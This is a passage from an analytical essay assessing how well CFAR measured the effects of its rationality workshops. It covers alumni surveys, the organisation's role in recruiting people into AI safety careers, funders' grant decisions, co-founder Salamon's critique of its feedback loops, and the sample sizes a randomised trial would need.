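A LessWrong post, *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, criticised the IEI on other grounds. It argued that because CFAR had invented the measure, nobody could use it to compare a workshop with other training. The measure also required alumni to remember their lives before the workshop and build a story about what had changed. The post proposed testing participants before and after on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include conscientiousness and emotional stability, and on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles that measures abstract reasoning.

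Keys replied that CFAR had measured the Big Five in its 2015 study, which the author hadn't known. In a longer reply, he explained why such scales had not helped CFAR much in improving the workshop. The results took several months to arrive and were too noisy to show whether one workshop had gone better than another. They also measured the workshop as a whole, so an instructor couldn't use them to learn whether a new version of the class on trigger-action plans was better than the old one. Finally, the scales were only loosely related to what CFAR cared about, and CFAR did not necessarily want a change that raised conscientiousness.

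He was right about the noise. The average gain in conscientiousness in the 2015 study was about 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes, and with 25 participants the margin of error is about 0.4 either way. Data from a single workshop could hardly show any effect on the trait, let alone a larger one than the previous workshop had.

But the IEI is no better in these respects. A career change can take years to appear. If 18% of participants have an IEI, a workshop of 25 will produce four or five on average, but chance could make the number anywhere from one to eight. The IEI also can't isolate the effect of a single class. Its one real advantage is relevance, which is why Keys thought it belonged in a report about impact on the world and the personality scores did not. He saw the standard scales as a sanity check on whether the workshop was doing anything. That seems fair, and a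 good reason to keep publishing them alongside the IEI. Keys said CFAR was still collecting the data and he was analysing a couple of years of it.

The case for Raven's Matrices was weaker. One commenter pointed out that almost every attempt to raise this kind of intelligence through training has failed, and that CFAR wasn't trying to. Keys added that a person could become a brilliant practical problem-solver without scoring any better on the puzzles. The author still liked that the test measures performance rather than self-description, and suspected that a calmer person would score higher.

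### Figures after 2017

In February 2018 CFAR and MIRI began running AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops to recruit and train people for technical safety research. About half the curriculum was rationality training and the other half covered AI safety. By August 2019, according to CFAR's *august newsletter* (2019), eight alumni had taken new full-time jobs in AI safety, and roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role.

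In a progress report that December, CFAR (2019) said that twelve AIRCS graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and that it believed the workshops had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine cases. Three of the 12 had since left those positions. The share of cases credited to AIRCS rose from about half to three quarters, but the December figure included internships, and CFAR judged the cause itself, using a weaker standard than "substantial". CFAR didn't say how many people had attended, so neither figure gives a success rate.

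The progress report also looked at how many researchers in the field had attended workshops. CFAR counted 66 technical researchers at MIRI, two university research centres, and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and workshops had apparently played a non-trivial role in the careers of at least 15. This is the closest CFAR came to the number missing from its 2017 report. If the judgements about those careers are right, CFAR had some influence on nearly a quarter of these researchers, which is a lot for a small nonprofit.

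The 38 are much weaker evidence. Researchers may have attended because they were already in the field, and MIRI used the workshops to find staff. MIRI (2019) told its donors that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS. A firm that recruits at one university will employ many of that university's graduates whether or not the teaching is good. Finding and assessing candidates is useful, but it is different from making people more rational. CFAR accepted that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and told donors who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR.

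CFAR wrote that even in the clearest cases, neither staff nor participants were good at predicting what would have happened without CFAR. It guessed that about half its total impact came from effects other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk. Its evidence for these effects was harder for outsiders to assess.

That last problem came up in *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a question session CFAR held on LessWrong the same month. One contributor to CFAR's work compared its knowledge to a carpenter's, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. A critic replied that anyone can inspect a carpenter's cabinets, but CFAR had trouble producing anything equivalent. The obvious equivalent is its alumni, but many of the best were already promising before they came to CFAR.

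Another participant asked whether CFAR had combined results from its follow-up questionnaires, and how much people improved. Nobody seems to have answered, although a staff member said elsewhere in the session that Keys was preparing data for the fundraiser. In the progress report, CFAR had promised a "2019 Impact Data" document with more detail. On 30 December, Telleen-Lawton (2019) told readers of *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* to expect posts from Keys about metrics soon. CFAR doesn't appear to have published the document or the posts.

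## What outsiders and CFAR's founder concluded about the route into AI safety

CFAR's funders had to decide whether to keep paying for workshops, but they lacked much of the data CFAR had promised. They relied mostly on alumni they knew about and on their own impressions of the organisation.

### What the funders relied on

In July 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes, gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. The foundation wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that CFAR's management and operations were below its usual standard and had seen only limited improvements in the previous two years. About 70% of the money was for fixing this, through measures such as higher salaries, an operations hire and outsourced accounting.

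Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it thought CFAR had already had some success in finding talented people and drawing them into work on AI risk. It based this view on conversations with Salamon and other contacts and on three examples it found plausible. Two were Wave, a money-transfer startup whose founder called CFAR influential in its success, and the founding of the Future of Life Institute. The third was the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been relatively successful at recruiting for MIRI and named as a possible exception to CFAR's slow progress. Open Philanthropy did not mention the 2012 trial or the 2015 survey study.

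After deciding on the grant but before publishing its reasons, Open Philanthropy finished an evaluation of MIRI that left it with a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of recruiting for MIRI, though it was still quite unsure. The estimate fell even though nothing about the programme or its hires had changed. A donor can accept every claim CFAR made about moving people into AI safety and still think the result worth little if they doubt the research those people went on to do. Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning.

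The foundation tied renewal to milestones that CFAR had set out, including the promised metrics on how alumni changed their plans. It also planned to look at whether organisations working on AI risk reported hiring anyone because of CFAR. That would have been a useful check, since employers have less reason than alumni to overstate a workshop's benefits.

In January 2018, a month after CFAR published its count of 159 alumni with an increase in expected impact, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of $1,000,000 over two years. It said CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement. It would judge the new grant mainly on whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence" that its programmes improved people's careers. It didn't say what it thought of the count, or what evidence would be adequate.

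Two years later Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $375,000, enough for about a year. It gave no reason for leaving, so outsiders can infer little from the exit about how it judged the evidence. It continued to fund some of CFAR's work, giving $700,000 in 2022 for a summer programme that CFAR ran for mathematically gifted school students. Open Philanthropy disclosed no ties to CFAR in its three announcements of general support, though CFAR staff reviewed each one before publication.

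Oliver Habryka, who worked on LessWrong and helped to choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, was much closer to CFAR. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), he explained why he had recommended giving it $150,000. He thought the introductory workshops had done good in three ways:

- They spread norms of good reasoning. His example was double crux, in which two people who disagree look for the underlying claims that would change their minds.
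- They made some participants much more competent, including people already working on existential risk.
- They turned passive members of the community into people with strong social ties to others working on existential risk.

Habryka gave no figures for any of these. He cared most about the first, because early arguments for AI risk were hard to test by experiment, so a community had to be able to assess them by reasoning. CFAR's surveys and career counts would not have measured such a benefit.

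He was less confident about CFAR's future. Many early staff had left, and those who remained seemed less interested in the introductory workshops and less focused on finding out what is true. But CFAR had skipped its 2018 fundraiser after mishandling a community dispute, and he thought that without a grant it might have to lay off much of its staff. The $150,000 was meant to keep CFAR going until he could look at it more closely. He recommended the same amount again that August, but a private donor paid it instead, according to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

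Habryka disclosed that LessWrong received operational support from CFAR, which technically made him a CFAR employee, and that he worked in the same building. He felt free to criticise the organisation but slightly hesitant to speak harshly of individuals. His list of doubts suggests he was candid. But his favourable view of the workshops' past rested on personal knowledge that an outsider couldn't check, and he belonged to the community he credited CFAR with improving.

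### Asking people who had already arrived

In its own studies, CFAR asked people who had attended its workshops what had happened to them afterward. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy instead surveyed people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work and asked what had led them to it. Longtermist work is intended to improve the long-run future, for example by reducing risks from AI or engineered diseases.

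Advisers in these fields nominated people whose careers looked especially valuable. Open Philanthropy invited 242 of them, offered each $200 for a survey that took two or three hours, and got 217 replies. It also weighted each respondent by a rough estimate of how much good their career would do, to see what had helped the most promising people.

The survey measured influence in four ways. Respondents first described, without a list to choose from, what had most increased the good they expected to do, and picked their top four factors. Open Philanthropy counted those top factors, and separately counted every factor respondents had mentioned. Later, respondents rated how much each of 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups had helped or hindered them, and named the three that had helped most.

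Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed CFAR in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. These three did as well as the top group, which included the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, on some measures but worse on others. CFAR came fourth in the unweighted count of top factors, but fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. Its share of the 867 listings was therefore below 2%, and a few different answers could have moved it several places.

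Those rankings also depend on how Open Philanthropy divided credit. When someone named a programme that MIRI and CFAR ran together, it gave each organisation half, a ratio that Salamon had recommended. It didn't adjust for size or cost, so fourth place doesn't mean that CFAR was the fourth-best use of a donation.

This survey is still some of the best evidence that CFAR mattered to people in the field. CFAR staff didn't choose the respondents or decide whose career counted as valuable, and respondents could name CFAR without being prompted. The survey wasn't fully independent, because CFAR's leaders were among those who commented on its design and some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. CFAR also borrowed the survey for its own evaluation, but Open Philanthropy left those responses out of its results.

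The survey relied on respondents to remember and judge which events had changed their lives, often several years later, and their answers shifted with the wording. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when people chose from a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they answered without one. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation, author or group among the most important factors in their lives, but preferred one they hadn't named when they saw the list.

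A larger limitation is that the survey reached only people who had made it into AI safety. If 15 respondents owed their careers to CFAR, the results would be the same whether 50 or 1,000 people had attended its workshops, though 15 out of 50 would be a much better record. Rose acknowledged that the data were mainly about success stories and would miss anyone whom these influences had driven away completely. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organisations and writings associated with the rationality community than for others, although some of these also had a large positive effect overall. Rose didn't publish separate figures for CFAR.

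### Salamon's explanation

In *Comment reply*, CFAR co-founder Salamon (2022) tried to explain why CFAR had got less far than one might have hoped in developing an art of rationality that helps people make progress on problems such as AI risk. She called the post personal guesswork and said other staff would disagree.

Her main explanation was that CFAR paid too little attention to whether a class helped anyone solve a difficult problem in the outside world. It kept or dropped classes according to whether staff found them useful, whether participants liked them, and whether participants seemed to have changed for the better, both at the time and months later. Checking whether a class helps with outside problems is slow and often disappointing, so an instructor who does it will tend to be less successful than one who teaches whatever participants like.

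Salamon had hoped that caring about AI safety would keep CFAR honest about whether its techniques worked, since people who badly need a technique to work have a reason to check. But it could take years to learn whether a technique had helped with AI safety, while CFAR could see almost at once whether the technique made people more willing to work on the problem. She thought the faster feedback had shaped the curriculum too much.

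Her example is internal double crux, in which a person holds a conversation between two conflicting parts of their own mind. She had developed it partly by watching mathematicians go back and forth over a proof until a result they knew to be true also felt true. CFAR ran many people through a 90-minute version about whether AI risk was real. She featured it prominently in the workshops for computer scientists and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, in large part because it often persuaded people to take AI risk seriously.

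In hindsight she suspected it often helped people talk themselves into things. A man she calls Bob had burnt out badly while working on AI safety. After a session with her, he was no longer very worried about burning out and went back to the work. About a year later he burnt out again. She had several similar stories about other people.

If CFAR had surveyed Bob six months after that session, it might well have counted him as a success, because he had switched to work that CFAR considered valuable and a CFAR technique had played a large part. The number of people entering AI safety can therefore rise while the quality of their reasoning falls, and CFAR may harm their reasoning by trying to increase their number. A few anecdotes can't show how often this happened. But Salamon's account is more credible than a similar complaint from a rival, because she designed the technique and had little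 to gain from criticising it.

She also gave examples of better feedback. Some of the programmes for MIRI researchers showed whether a technique helped with actual research, and CFAR kept a few techniques on that basis.

Several commenters thought she was too pessimistic. One argued that CFAR "actually got quite far" and had produced a balanced workshop that benefited most participants. This commenter partly blamed CFAR's surroundings, because AI safety gives even less reliable feedback than rationality teaching does, and the San Francisco Bay Area rewards persuasiveness.

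A former employee objected more fundamentally that CFAR had attempted something extremely hard and was likely to fail in some way however well it was run. There may have been very few people with the right qualities for CFAR to find, and the training might take ten years to show results. If so, a one-year follow-up would miss most of the benefit. That is possible, but a ten-year delay would also make it very hard to tell good training from bad, so this argument gives a donor no more reason for confidence than Salamon's explanation does.

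In reply, Salamon agreed that CFAR had done real good and listed examples, including friendships, useful classes and workshops at which people became more reflective for at least a few days. She guessed that CFAR had helped effective altruism hold on to its concern for true beliefs, but said she wasn't sure which way the effect had gone. That possible benefit was close to the one Habryka valued most when he recommended the grant.

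Another commenter had hoped that CFAR would invent "rationality trials", artificial challenges that are hard to game and that predict success at real tasks. Someone familiar with CFAR's work replied that many people had looked at the idea briefly, found it hard and moved on to something more promising. This person knew of no sustained attempt by CFAR to build such a test.

### Measurement since the 2025 return

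CFAR has kept its feedback surveys. According to CFAR, participants' favourite activity at the November 2025 workshop was one in which they took turns working on a problem of their choice while a partner assisted. CFAR also invites volunteers to spend an hour helping to test techniques (CFAR, 2025). The surveys and tests can improve a class, but they are much like the feedback that Salamon had found inadequate three years earlier.

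When CFAR announced its return, it still listed a shortage of "grounding data" among its unsolved puzzles. Salamon compared its workshops with the Burning Man festival, where people experiment with their identities but also have to repair complicated electronics in a desert without spare parts. They quickly learn from the repairs whether their new way of thinking works. She wrote that CFAR's workshops had too little of this and asked readers for ideas.

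She hopes to learn about long-term effects from a revived alumni community. She tentatively plans to give each participant membership for a year or two, after which it would lapse unless they volunteered, donated or made something for other alumni. This may well make the community livelier, but its members would be a poor sample for measuring impact, because the people who got least from the workshop would be the most likely to leave. CFAR could avoid this by following up with everyone who attended, including lapsed members.

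CFAR's instructors now all work very part-time, partly so that their income and sense of purpose don't depend on CFAR. Salamon thinks this makes it easier to ask whether CFAR should change course or shut down. The arrangement may also make honest measurement easier, though CFAR doesn't appear to have announced a comparison group for the new workshops.

### What a decisive test would take

A trial of career effects would need to be much larger than the one CFAR ran in 2012, but it wouldn't be complicated. CFAR could admit a random selection of its borderline applicants. Two years later, someone who didn't know who had attended could look up what each applicant was doing.

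Suppose that 10% of these applicants would enter AI safety work anyway, and that 20% would do so after a workshop. Both rates are invented for illustration. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or about 200, which makes 400 in all. The middle term reflects how much each group's result would vary by chance.

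CFAR once told applicants that most workshops had around 32 participants. About six people from a workshop that size would be expected to be in safety work, compared with three in an equally large control group. A trial that small would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 200 workshop places would fill six workshops and part of a seventh. CFAR ran eight workshops in 2017, so the trial would have taken about a year if every participant had come through the lottery. More realistically, CFAR might have set aside eight places at each workshop, and the trial would then have needed 25 workshops and about three years.

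Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10% to 15%, would take about 680 people in each group, or 21 full workshops. CFAR ran about sixty retreats in its first eight years, so even a trial of this size was possible in principle, but it would have needed far more borderline applicants than CFAR probably had. A funder could have helped by paying for a joint trial across several programmes.

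The result of such a trial would apply to borderline applicants and might not hold for the exceptional ones who account for much of CFAR's claimed impact. Someone who joined MIRI six months early because of a workshop would look no different from the control group after two years, so researchers would need to check at several dates, and for long enough to notice people like Bob. A trial that counted only jobs also couldn't show whether CFAR had improved people's judgement or merely persuaded them.

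Newer fellowships that train AI safety researchers, such as MATS, which pairs participants with research mentors, face the same selection problem as CFAR's AI programmes. If 75% of a fellowship's alumni worked in AI safety two years later, along with 60% of the applicants it narrowly rejected, the fellowship would have raised its participants' chance of working in the field by at most about 15 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller, because the selectors had judged the people they admitted to be stronger. Following up rejected applicants costs little compared with running a fellowship, and choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would remove most of the remaining doubt.
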